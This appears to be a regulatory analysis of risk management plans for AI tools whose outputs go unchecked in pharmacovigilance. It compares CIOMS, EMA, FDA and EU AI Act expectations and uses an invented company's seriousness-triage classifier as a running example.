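# Risk management plans for AI that works without human review in drug safety

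## How drug safety work runs and where AI acts unchecked

Pharmacovigilance, or drug safety, is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines, mostly after they go on sale. Clinical trials enrol too few people, for too short a time, to reveal every side effect, so regulators and drug companies rely on reports from patients, doctors and pharmacists. In response to the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, the World Health Organization set up a programme in 1968 for countries to share these reports. The basic unit is the case report, formally an individual case safety report (ICSR), which describes a suspected side effect in one patient. Most case reports pass through the marketing authorisation holder, the company that is licensed to sell the medicine and legally responsible for monitoring its safety.

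Working groups of regulators, companies and academics at the Geneva-based Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) write much of the guidance on drug safety. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes one regulator that holds more than 28 million reports on drugs and biologics and receives about 8,000 more each day. Report volumes jumped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and CIOMS now calls automation in drug safety "no longer an option but an essential need". Some of that automation works without anyone checking the result first.

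### From a phone call to a regulator's database

In an invented case, a woman in Lyon calls a drug company's information line. She fainted in the street three days after starting a new blood pressure tablet, and a hospital kept her overnight.

The first step is intake, when the call handler writes down who the patient is, which medicine she took and what happened. The date matters because the legal deadline runs from it. Reports also reach companies by email, on scanned forms, through clinical studies and in journal articles. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the US rule in the eCFR (the online text of federal regulations, as of July 2026), lists 34 items for a case report. They include the patient's age and weight, the dose, the lot number and whether the reaction eased when the patient stopped the drug. Few callers can supply them all, so staff often have to call back.

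Next comes triage, which sorts reports by urgency, mainly by whether the case meets the legal definition of serious. Under the US rule, a reaction is serious if it results in death, danger to life, hospital admission or a longer stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Another "important medical event" may also count if, on medical judgement, it could lead to one of those outcomes without treatment. The rule gives convulsions that do not lead to admission as an example. The woman's night in hospital probably makes her case serious. If she had fainted, hit her head and gone home, someone would have had to judge whether her case was serious.

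During data entry, staff put the story into database fields. Large companies usually process cases in English, so somebody translates the French notes. In an example from CIOMS, one company and its contractor covered 16 languages across 32 countries, and translation took about half of the effort they spent on foreign-language reports. Staff then code the reaction in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, a standard vocabulary that lets computers count reports of the same reaction together. "Fainted", "passed out" and "blacked out" can all be coded as *syncope*. Staff also search for duplicates, since the woman's doctor may have reported the same episode.

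After a quality check, a medically trained assessor reads the case and judges whether the tablet could have caused the fainting and, for US purposes, whether the reaction is expected, meaning the product label already lists it. A reaction that is more severe or more specific than the label describes still counts as unexpected. For example, liver tissue death is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis.

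The company then submits the case electronically to the regulators' databases, which are EudraVigilance in the EU and the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) in the US. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, pools reports from around the world.

Signal detection uses all the reports together. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm, strong enough to investigate. One common screen, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of a medicine's reports that mention a reaction by the same share among reports on other medicines. If fainting appeared in 4% of reports on the woman's tablet and 1% of reports on everything else, the ratio would be 4. Analysts triage the medicine-reaction pairs that stand out, check whether each signal is credible and then evaluate it against other evidence, such as trials and health records.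 This can lead to a changed label or a warning letter to doctors.

### Reporting deadlines

Article 107 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets the EU time limits of 15 and 90 days. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Companies' reporting of side effects* gives companies the same limits as working time frames.

| Company's report | European Union | United States |
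|---|---|---|
| Serious | 15 days, wherever in the world the reaction occurred | 15 calendar days if the reaction is also unexpected, whether foreign or domestic; otherwise in the next periodic report |
| Non-serious | 90 days if the reaction occurred in the EU; no duty to submit it to EudraVigilance if it occurred elsewhere | In the next periodic report: quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly |
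| Clock starts | The day after the company learns of the event | When the company first receives the information |

US periodic reports are due within 30 days of the end of a quarter, or within 60 days of the approval anniversary once they become annual. They leave out ordinary cases from foreign marketing, the scientific literature and post-marketing studies.

The seriousness label therefore determines when a regulator learns of a case, and sometimes whether it does. If someone wrongly marks the Lyon case non-serious, the company has 90 days instead of 15 to send it to EudraVigilance. If the woman had fainted in São Paulo, the same mistake would mean the company didn't have to send the case to Brazil's regulator at all. If the company also sells the tablet in the US, where the product label does not mention fainting, the Lyon case is due at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within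 15 days. Marked non-serious, it would not have to be reported there either, because it would count as an ordinary foreign case. A US case with the same mistake could go unreported for about four months under quarterly reporting, or 14 months under annual reporting.

The EU is replacing the 2001 directive. The law firm Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) reports that the texts of the new directive and regulation were still provisional in May 2026, with formal adoption expected by the end of the year and a 24-month transition for many provisions. The European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* also puts the end of the transition in 2028. A company setting up a tool now should plan around the existing time limits and check the new text before it takes effect.

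### In the loop, on the loop and in command

CIOMS takes three terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on trustworthy AI. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, the system decides by itself, and people help design and monitor it. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its legal and social effects, and decides whether and when to use it. One tool can have all three kinds of oversight. Managers choose to build it (in command), safety staff help assemble its test data and later check its quality (on the loop), and an assessor may still confirm each result (in the loop).

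CIOMS uses "on the loop" inconsistently. Chapter 4 gives it the meaning just set out, under which a tool can run for months while people monitor only its error statistics. In the executive summary, the machine makes a decision by itself or returns a result "that is checked by a human", so a manager who had read only the summary could reasonably conclude that somebody looks at each result. CIOMS acknowledges that the boundaries between the three terms vary from source to source. Here, "on the loop" has the Chapter 4 meaning.

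For a risk plan it is more useful to ask whether any person sees the output before it takes effect. If nobody does, the output is unchecked, and this is what "without human oversight" means in what follows. "Takes effect" means that something happens on the strength of the output, for example that a report joins the 90-day queue. A reviewer who samples last week's outputs does not make them checked, although the sampling may be very useful. Nor does an unchecked output imply that the tool has no people around it. They may have designed it, they may read its statistics every morning, and they may be able to switch it off. (CIOMS wants a risk assessment behind any decision to leave humans out of the loop altogether.)

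A tool may have only partial human review, settling the easy cases alone and passing the hard ones to a specialist. The risk management plan has to cover the easy cases because no one checks them.

### What the tools do now

CIOMS lists tools in routine use that their owners have described publicly. The first two columns below come from that list, with its two kinds of statistical signal screening merged. The third column is an inference from how such tools work, because CIOMS does not record whether a person confirms each output.

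| Task | Where it is in routine use | What could pass unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Coding medicine names | VigiBase | A report coded to the wrong product |
| Detecting duplicates | FAERS, VigiBase | A genuine report set aside as a copy |
| Triage of case reports | Swedish Medical Products Agency, drug companies | A report ranked too low for anyone to read soon |
| Statistical screening for signals | Regulators, international bodies, drug companies | A medicine and reaction that fall below the threshold |
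| Grouping similar reports | VigiBase | Little, since analysts read the groups |
| Searching the literature | EudraVigilance, the Dutch centre Lareb | An article screened out before anyone reads it |

In several of these rows, people read what the tool shows them, but nobody checks what it leaves out. Statistical screening has worked this way since the late 1990s because there are too many combinations of medicine and reaction for staff to read them all.

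The duplicate detector at the regulator with 28 million reports is the clearest case of a tool acting alone. It first discards pairs of reports that differ too much on age, sex and similar features. An algorithm then scores how alike the remaining pairs are, using both the database fields and the free text. The software groups pairs that score above a tested threshold and splits the groups into tight clusters. In each cluster it picks one report as the reference and flags the others as duplicates. By 30 July 2025 it had screened more than 30 million reports. CIOMS accepts that the output "cannot be reviewed and confirmed by humans" at that volume.

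Reviewers at this regulator can still inspect a group and change the reference report when they study a case series by hand, which keeps a person in the loop for the cases they happen to open. The pipeline is also designed to remove flagged duplicates from the statistical screens, where nobody would look at them individually, but when CIOMS wrote, the regulator had not finished that part and lacked a solid quality assurance plan.

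Other tools in the CIOMS use cases only assist. A translation assistant, launched in 2021, began with Portuguese and now also covers Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. It cut translation effort by about 30% in the Portuguese pilot. A human translator has checked every output from the start, but fewer than one in ten now needs correcting, so the team is considering checking only a sample. Most translations would then go unchecked, so a risk plan has to treat the change as a new use of the tool, even though the software would stay the same.

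As a proof of concept, a drug company used GPT-4, a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to generate text), to read source documents and fill in data entry fields. On average it extracted 69.4 data points per case, of which people had to correct 2.4. The company estimated a time saving of 39%, or about 20 minutes per case, with staff checking everything. Users of a safety document search assistant at another organisation also judge its answers themselves, and nobody had collected formal performance figures for it.

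Three more CIOMS use cases are studies, and none of them describes live use:

- A language model turned plain-English questions into database queries. It passed 78% of the tests once it had a document explaining the database, against 8% without one.
- A statistical model predicted whether assessors would judge that a drug had caused a reaction. It found 90% of the pairs that they had linked, and 78% of the pairs it flagged were right.
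- Another method looked for signals that a second medicine in the same reports could explain. In a test on migraine drugs it dismissed between 13% and 20% of the signals, depending on the comparison drug.

The signal-dismissal method would matter most if someone ran it unattended, since a dismissed signal gives nobody a reason to look again.

Regulators expect the list to grow. EMA (2026), in notes of a February meeting with industry, set out seven emerging uses across the European network's signal detection work:

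- screening the literature for case reports
- triaging serious reports
- detecting and validating drug reactions in real-world data, such as health records
- monitoring the literature for signals
- extracting data on reactions
- adjudicating cases with AI support
- building a knowledge base of past signal reviews

EMA did not specify a level of human review for any of them, and it plans question-and-answer guidance on AI in drug safety. Marshall (2026) reported in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* that Britain's medicines regulator committed in October to using AI to spot safety problems earlier.

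Much less is public about companies' use of AI. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) records that they use or are exploring AI for case intake, data extraction, MedDRA coding, translation, writing case narratives and medical review, which covers nearly every step in handling the Lyon call. The entry does not separate tools in use from ideas under discussion. CIOMS adds that companies may largely buy such tools from software vendors, who do not publish descriptions of them. It is therefore unknown how many reports already go through a company without anyone reading them.

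### Two kinds of risk plan

In the drug industry, "risk management plan" means a document about a medicine. EU law requires one with an application for authorisation. According to the text on EU Monitor, the plan describes the risk management system that the applicant will introduce "for the medicinal product concerned". For the blood pressure tablet, it would cover the known and suspected harms, the gaps in the evidence and the steps to reduce the risks.

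An AI risk plan covers how the software could go wrong, how the company tested it, who oversees it, when the company will reassess it and how work continues if it fails. For example, a tablet's risk management plan might list fainting as a risk, while the AI risk plan would cover the chance that the software files a report of fainting in the wrong queue. A company can have a sound plan for every medicine it sells and still lack one for the software that reads its mail.

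### A running example

The following sections use one invented company as an example. It receives 100,000 case reports a year (about 274 a day), of which 20,000 are serious. A large language model classifies each report as serious or non-serious. Reports classified as serious go to a human assessor. No one reads the rest before they enter the database or, where the law requires, go to regulators.

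The set-up is plausible. EMA's list includes triage of serious reports, and in a 2023 discussion paper summarised by CIOMS, the FDA saw potential for AI to determine how serious a reported outcome was.

In this company, only the non-serious label goes unchecked, because a person looks at every report the model labels serious. If the model made no mistakes, 80,000 reports a year, or four in every five, would go through without anyone having to read them, which is the system's appeal. The risk is that the model will label some of the 20,000 serious reports non-serious. Every 1% it mislabels puts 200 serious reports in the slow queue or in no queue at all, and the company can learn the true percentage only by testing.

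## What regulators require when no person checks the output

EU and US reporting rules do not expressly forbid a drug company from processing case reports that no person has read. They set deadlines and hold the company responsible for meeting them, whatever tools it uses. Almost everything regulators and experts have written about unchecked outputs in drug safety is guidance, which a company may depart from. But a company that does so will have little to show in its defense if an inspector finds serious reports in the queue for less urgent cases.

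### The CIOMS rule on absent oversight

CIOMS addresses this most directly, in the human oversight chapter of its December 2025 report. The chapter begins with the principle that "some level of human oversight is always required". If a process has no human in or on the loop, the company should justify that choice with a risk assessment and have measures in place to reduce the risk. This applies to supporting processes, such as duplicate detection, as well as major ones, such as triage.

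The rule contradicts itself if it always requires human oversight but sometimes allows none. It makes sense if there is always a human in command, meaning a manager who decides whether the tool runs at all, but the working group does not say this.

The ambiguity of the phrase "human-in/on-the-loop" causes a more practical difficulty. In the example company, safety staff helped to build the test data and will monitor the error figures, so there are people on the loop but nobody in it. On a narrow reading, the rule applies only when both are missing, and the company needs no special justification for its 80,000 unread reports. On a broad reading, the rule applies when either is missing, and the company does need one. It is safer to plan on the broad reading, because CIOMS ties the amount of monitoring to the potential impact of an undetected mistake, and here a mistake may mean that a regulator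 receives a serious case late or never.

CIOMS also says a company must consider restoring a manual step, with a person fully in control of the final output, when the tool does worse than people, when cases are complex or ambiguous, or when the risk is unacceptably high. The working group sees room for automation with little human intervention in basic tasks, such as coding reactions or removing personal data, but judging how a medicine relates to a reaction often needs a person in the loop.

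Triage for seriousness falls somewhere between those tasks. A report that mentions a death or a night in hospital is serious by legal definition. Most of the reports that the example company plans to leave unread will mention neither, and deciding whether those events were medically important takes judgement. Unless the company sets the model to pass doubtful reports to a person, some of them will go unread.

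The report is a consensus document, not law, so no authority can penalise a company simply for departing from it. Under its disclaimer, the authors alone are responsible for its views. It will probably influence future regulatory guidance, however, because EMA described it to industry in February 2026 as an important foundation for that guidance.

### What EMA expects of a model with no human in the loop

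EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) gives companies more freedom in drug safety than elsewhere. A tool that classifies reports or scores their severity may keep learning from new data while in use, which EMA does not accept for models in pivotal trials, the late-stage studies that support a medicine's approval. The company remains responsible for validating the model, monitoring it and documenting its performance. It must also include the tool in its pharmacovigilance system, the organisation and procedures it uses to meet its legal duties.

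When discussing deployment, EMA asks for a "system risk management plan" for all AI models, "especially those where there is no human-in-the-loop". The plan should describe how the algorithm is likely to fail and the consequences of a wrong classification. It should also cover monitoring and correction, including what would trigger a suspension of the model and how staff would carry it out.

In the passage on drug safety, EMA does not ask for a person to read individual outputs. It does want close human supervision when companies use generative language models for product information, the official text that tells doctors and patients how to use a medicine, because these models tend to produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete. Companies must also have quality reviews in place before they submit such text. A language model that reads case reports has the same weakness. EMA may have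 accepted the difference because of the volume of reports, or because a single report usually matters less than a product label, but it gives no reason in the paper.

How much the paper demands depends on whether the tool counts as "high patient risk", a label EMA gives to systems that affect patient safety. EMA does not sort drug safety tools into risk classes. A classifier that can delay serious reports plausibly qualifies, and the label would have several consequences for the example company:

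- If it buys the model, EMA expects the supplier to have provided details of how it developed the model through EMA's formal qualification procedure, for that specific use.
- It should test the model on newly collected data that represent the reports it will meet in use.
- It must re-evaluate performance after any non-trivial change to the software or hardware that supports the model.

The expectation about suppliers would be the hardest to meet. A general-purpose language model has many uses, and its developer has little reason to take it through a medicines regulator's procedure for one of them. EMA designed that procedure for methods used in developing medicines, so it is also unclear how it would work for triaging reports about medicines already on sale.

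Whatever the risk class, EMA prefers transparent models, whose workings people can follow. It will accept a "black box" model if the developer shows that transparent models perform worse. The example company should therefore test a simpler classifier alongside its language model and keep the results, even if it doesn't plan to use the classifier.

EMA's reflection paper does not bind companies. The accompanying web page, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*, presents it as "current thinking". The binding rules are older and not specific to AI. The EU requires every marketing authorisation holder to run a pharmacovigilance system supported by a quality system, under implementing rules that Regulation 2025/1466 recently amended. An inspector could therefore treat an unmonitored classifier as a failure of the quality system without relying on the reflection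 paper.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US postmarketing reporting rule requires a company to "promptly review" all the information it receives about adverse drug experiences and to have written procedures for evaluating and reporting them. The rule does not specify whether software may do the reviewing. A cautious lawyer might argue that a person must read each report, while another might answer that the company can review reports through whatever procedure it has validated.

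The FDA's fullest treatment of AI in this area is its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which offers a seven-step method for showing that a model is credible. The company defines the question the model will answer, describes the context of use (the model's exact task and how people will use its output) and rates the risk. It then plans how to establish that the model is reliable enough, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

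The draft covers models that produce information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. This appears to include a company's internal triage, because the FDA counts actions that companies take to comply with its rules as regulatory decisions, including those on postmarketing requirements. It also lists the processing of adverse event information for reporting among its example uses.

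The guidance excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting a submission, provided that it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A tool that shares out cases among staff according to their workload would probably fall outside the guidance. The seriousness classifier is also part of an internal workflow, but its errors can delay the report of a serious reaction to the regulator by months, so the exclusion should not apply to it. The FDA invites companies to ask early if they are unsure.

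The draft does not bar a model from acting alone. Under the FDA's method, a model that is the sole basis for a decision has more influence on it, so its risk rating is higher and the company needs more evidence. When a person works with the model, the FDA wants the company to test how the two perform together. If the example company removes its reviewers, they can no longer make up for the model's errors in that test.

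A footnote covers drug safety. Companies do not generally send the FDA their pharmacovigilance procedures, but keep them on file and produce them on request, for example during an inspection. The FDA accepts that a company may complete all seven steps without talking to the agency first. The agency discusses AI in drug safety through its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, but does not use the programme to advise on compliance. As a result, the first FDA official to read the example company's justification may be an inspector investigating a problem. Under the same footnote, the company remains responsible for its surveillance and reporting duties whatever technology it uses.

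In June 2026 the FDA's web page still described the guidance as a draft and "Not for implementation". Even in final form, it would not be binding. The FDA uses "should" to mean a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance still shows what the agency's staff consider good evidence.

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly issued a shorter document, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. It lists ten principles that developers "can consider", including human-centric design, a risk-based approach, a clear context of use, risk-based assessment of performance, and management over the whole life cycle. In its announcement, FDA (2026) applied them to AI that generates evidence in all phases of a drug's life and named stronger pharmacovigilance among the expected benefits, so they are relevant to drug safety. None of the ten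 headings concerns the review of individual outputs, so the example company would learn little from them about whether it can drop its reviewers.

### When the EU AI Act would apply

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding, but its heaviest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and must pass an outside body's assessment before sale. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices but not those on medicines. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers hiring, credit scoring, policing and the triage of emergency patients, among others, with exceptions for some narrow tasks.

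Annex III does not list sorting case reports. Its closest entry is emergency triage, which covers people waiting for care, but the woman in Lyon had already left hospital when she called. The example company's classifier is therefore probably not high-risk.

That could change if the company used the software for another purpose. EMA notes that AI used in the clinical management of an individual patient may count as a medical device. If the company adapted its model to tell callers whether they should see a doctor, the new version could be a device. If the device rules then required an outside assessment, it would also be high-risk under the AI Act.

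Article 9 would then require a risk management system for the tool's whole life. The provider (the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name) must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how likely and how severe they are. It must also take account of what it learns once the system is in use, reduce the risks and judge whether those that remain are acceptable. It must test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance.

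Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people need to understand its limits, watch for their tendency to over-trust it (automation bias), and be able to disregard an output, reverse it or stop the system. The oversight should match the risk, the context and how autonomously the system acts.

None of that creates a general duty to read every output before it takes effect. The Act does require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, which suggests that its drafters wrote in a check on each result where they wanted one. Even a high-risk tool might therefore act on its own, if the people who monitor it can detect errors and undo them. That would be hard to show for a seriousness classifier, because an overseer can reverse a wrong "non-serious" label only after somebody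 has found it, and by then the 15-day reporting deadline may have passed.

As CIOMS points out, organisations must make sure that staff who operate AI systems know enough about them. This duty, which the Act calls AI literacy, applies whatever the system's risk class. The European Commission has proposed loosening it.

The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025 that also covered the Act's timetable. As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied the high-risk duties to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company that might have a high-risk tool should take the dates from the amended Act, not the proposal. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of the group that steers data and AI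 work for Europe's medicines regulators, Commission staff agreed to summarise any implications of the final text for medicines law.

### Stricter rules in manufacturing

Regulators have gone much further on AI in drug factories. The EU plans to add an Annex 22 on AI to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft published for consultation in July 2025 covers critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Manufacturers could use only static models in these applications, meaning models that do not learn while in use, and the models would have to give the same output every time for the same input. The draft rules out generative AI and large language models there. If manufacturers use them for other tasks, qualified staff must make sure that the outputs are suitable.

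The example company could not run its classifier under that standard, because the tool is a large language model and its misses affect patient safety. The draft also bans learning in use, which EMA permits for drug safety tools. The same model could therefore be allowed in a company's safety department but prohibited in its factory.

The final annex may not keep the ban as drafted. EMA reported in February 2026 that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. Industry associations asked for more flexibility, including permission to use generative AI in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supports it. The regulators at the February meeting took no position and passed the request to the people revising the annex. They expected to publish by the end of the year. According to EMA's minutes, by June the expected date had moved to early 2027, with a workshop planned for July.

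The FDA sent Warning Letter 320-26-58 (2026) to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan manufacturer, over its unchecked use of AI after inspecting its plant. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the company told inspectors that it had used AI to create its product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA replied that an authorised person in the quality unit, the department that approves such documents, must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later repeated this and said the agency would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation.

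Taken literally, this would end unchecked outputs in drug manufacturing. National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how much review is enough, or whether a well-validated tool would need less. The article also describes the manufacturer's conduct as extreme, because the company had relied on AI even to learn the FDA's rules.

The letter doesn't apply directly to drug safety, because it rests on the manufacturing regulations, which make the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. The reporting rule for side effects has no quality unit and no equivalent sign-off for each case. Still, the letter shows how one part of the FDA reacts when a company hands over a regulated task and cannot show that anyone looked at the result. The example company's managers should assume that a drug safety inspector might take a similar view. Their defence would be the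 evidence they gathered before they removed the reviewers. Purolea seems to have had no such evidence.

### Guidance still to come

EMA is preparing a questions-and-answers document on AI in pharmacovigilance with the regulators' drug safety committee. It chose that format so that staff can add entries as new cases arise. In May 2026, EMA launched a survey to decide what the document should cover, and both regulators and companies replied. In June, EMA recorded that human oversight was the most critical topic in the early results. The public consultation on the draft should open in the second quarter of 2027, so a final text is unlikely before the second half of that year.

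Companies have also told EMA that their priorities include validation, performance monitoring, transparency and what inspectors will look for. Inspectors' expectations matter most for a company planning to remove human review, since neither EMA's paper nor the FDA's draft specifies what evidence inspectors should accept. The answers may still be fairly general. In February, regulators warned industry, which had asked for templates and checklists, that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context, as EMA noted.

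The questions and answers could gain somewhat more status under the European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. Article 31 would require EMA to develop guidance on AI across the life of a medicine, and the questions and answers will feed into that guidance. Industry has asked what legal status the answers would have, but EMA's notes of the June meeting include no direct reply.

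The US FDA's drug centre includes AI as one of 14 topics on its 2026 guidance agenda, which also covers electronic submission of safety reports, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the FDA also plans to propose modernising the reporting regulations themselves, partly to make safety reports more useful and the system more efficient. That proposal would matter more than the guidance because the resulting rule would bind companies. The rule would also be the obvious place to settle whether software can "promptly review" a report, if the agency wants to do so.

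The pace of the FDA's work on AI is uncertain. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the departure of the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft names as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Since an executive order in September, the FDA has written "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which affects searches for updates. The agency has been more active on medical devices, where risk ratings proposed in an August 2026 discussion paper would depend partly on how independently a device acts, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026).

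EMA reports that Japan's medicines regulator and Health Canada observe a joint EMA-FDA group on AI in pharmacovigilance, and that the wider coalition of medicines regulators has also discussed the subject. EMA and the FDA also planned to publish a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms in the last quarter of 2026, which might reduce confusion about who is in or on the loop. Canada already has a binding rule on automated decisions, but it applies to government departments, not drug companies. As CIOMS explains, the departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a scored questionnaire, before they start using an automated decision system.

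### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal status | Covers drug safety tools? | Position on unchecked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US reporting rules | Binding | Yes, whatever technology the company uses | No express ban; the company must meet the deadlines, and in the US must "promptly review" what it receives |
| CIOMS report (December 2025) | Expert consensus, not binding | Yes, it is specific to them | Some oversight always; a risk assessment and mitigation if no human is in or on the loop |
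| EMA reflection paper (2024) | Not binding | Yes | A risk plan for every model, especially those with no human in the loop |
| FDA draft guidance (January 2025) | Draft, and not binding even when final | Yes, if errors could affect patient safety | Allowed, but a model that decides alone needs more evidence |
| EMA-FDA principles (January 2026) | Voluntary | Yes, in general terms | No specific position |
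| EU AI Act | Binding | AI literacy duty, yes; high-risk duties, probably not for sorting reports | For high-risk tools, people must be able to monitor, override and stop the system |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft; final text due early 2027 | No, manufacturing only | No generative AI in critical uses; qualified staff answer for its outputs elsewhere |
| FDA warning letter (April 2026) | Enforces binding manufacturing rules | No, manufacturing only | The quality unit must review and clear any output of an AI agent |
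| EMA questions and answers | Consultation due in the second quarter of 2027 | Yes | Not yet published; human oversight led the survey of topics |

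## Rating the risk of an unchecked output

CIOMS and the FDA both expect the testing, paperwork and human oversight of an AI tool to increase with its risk, so a company has to rate that risk before writing the rest of its plan. No formula gives the rating, so safety staff, data scientists and managers have to agree on it, and an inspector may later disagree. The FDA's draft guidance, though not binding, sets out the clearest method.

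### The FDA's first three steps

In step 1 the company writes down the question of interest, meaning the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. The example company would do better to ask which reports can go without a human reader, because that decision could harm someone. Asking which queue each report should join would make the decision sound administrative.

Step 2 is to define the context of use, including whether any other information will help answer the question. In the running example, no other information will help, because the model alone decides which reports are non-serious.

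In step 3, the company rates the model risk by combining two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong, and the FDA asks companies to consider both the severity and probability of the harm. The company rates the two factors independently and places them on a matrix, where the risk rises from low to high as either increases. The FDA adapted this approach from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

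Model risk in this sense depends on how the model is used, so the same model could be low-risk in one task and high-risk in another. A company can lower the model's influence by using it more cautiously, but it cannot lower the decision consequence, which depends only on the question.

The FDA illustrates the steps with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant had 24 hours of inpatient monitoring after a dose. Some turned out to be at low risk, so the drug's developer now proposes a model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Those with a low predicted risk would go home and be monitored as outpatients. The question of interest is which participants can skip the inpatient stay. Under the context of use, the model alone determines this, so its influence is high. The consequence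 is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where proper treatment may not be available. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

In a second example, an AI system uses images to check whether every vial of Drug B, an injectable, contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the risk as medium.

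### What removing the reviewer does to the rating

While an assessor reads every case report, the model's label is evidence alongside the assessor's own reading. Once the company stops reading the reports labelled non-serious, the label is the only evidence, as with Drug A. The model's influence is then at the top of the scale, and only the decision consequence can still change the risk rating. The FDA gives no example that combines high influence with low consequence. If the two factors count equally, such a tool would be medium risk, so an unchecked output could hardly ever be low risk.

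Only the non-serious label has high influence. A report wrongly labelled serious still goes to an assessor, so the mistake mostly wastes the assessor's time.

Sampling would be a weaker reason for a lower rating here than it is for the manufacturer of Drug B. The manufacturer tests its sample before it releases the batch, and a bad result can hold back every vial. The example company would sample reports that had already joined the 90-day queue, and finding one wrong label would not correct the rest. Sampling would show how often the model errs, but it would not check every report. A separate automatic search of every report for words such as "died" or "hospital" would reduce the model's influence more, because it adds other evidence before the label takes effect.

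The consequence is harder to rate for case reports than for Drug A. A wrong decision about a trial participant can kill that participant, whereas a wrong label on a case report will seldom hurt the patient it describes, whose reaction has usually already happened. It can still hurt later patients if regulators learn of a danger months late. High is the safer rating, although a company could argue for medium because most single reports make no difference to how soon that happens. The missed reports could include deaths, some might never reach a regulator, and a late report breaches the reporting rules even if nobody comes to harm. The FDA's definition also covers only a single wrong decision, and the example company would leave about 80,000 reports a year unread.

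The FDA expects stricter performance thresholds for models rated high-risk and may ask for full details of the model, its data and its training. It may ask for very little about some low-risk models.

### Factors the matrix leaves out

CIOMS names five considerations: the AI technology, the context of use, the likelihood of something going wrong, how easily people could detect it, and its potential impact. It reprints the FDA matrix as one possible structure but gives no formula for combining the five.

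To assess the technology, CIOMS asks whether the model keeps learning in use, how good its data are, and how new and mature it is. It urges particular caution with generative models, partly because they can produce different outputs from the same input. In systems built from several AI agents, one agent's failure can spread to the others. These points count against the example company's language model, although a simpler classifier doing the same job would fall in the same square of the FDA matrix.

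The context of use includes whether the tool serves a critical process. European good practice guidelines treat both case report handling and signal management as critical, so this criterion does little to distinguish drug safety tools. CIOMS offers more useful distinctions, listing public health emergencies, novel substances and clinical trial cases as examples of high-risk contexts. The example company could let the classifier run unchecked for a tablet that has been on sale for 30 years and keep human readers for a medicine it launched last spring.

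An error's impact can be low when its likelihood is high, and vice versa. CIOMS expects a duplicate detector on a very large database to miss some duplicates, with little or no effect on patient safety. Late detection of a very serious signal, while huge numbers of people are taking the medicine, is very rare but could be disastrous for public health. CIOMS calls this a black swan event.

Detectability is the most important factor to add to the matrix for unchecked outputs, because a company that removes its reviewers loses the people most likely to notice a mistake before it takes effect. The FDA acknowledges in a footnote that some risk management tools include detectability, but the matrix does not.

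### Canada's scoring tool

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 about mitigation are worth up to 77 (75 according to CIOMS).

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
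| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

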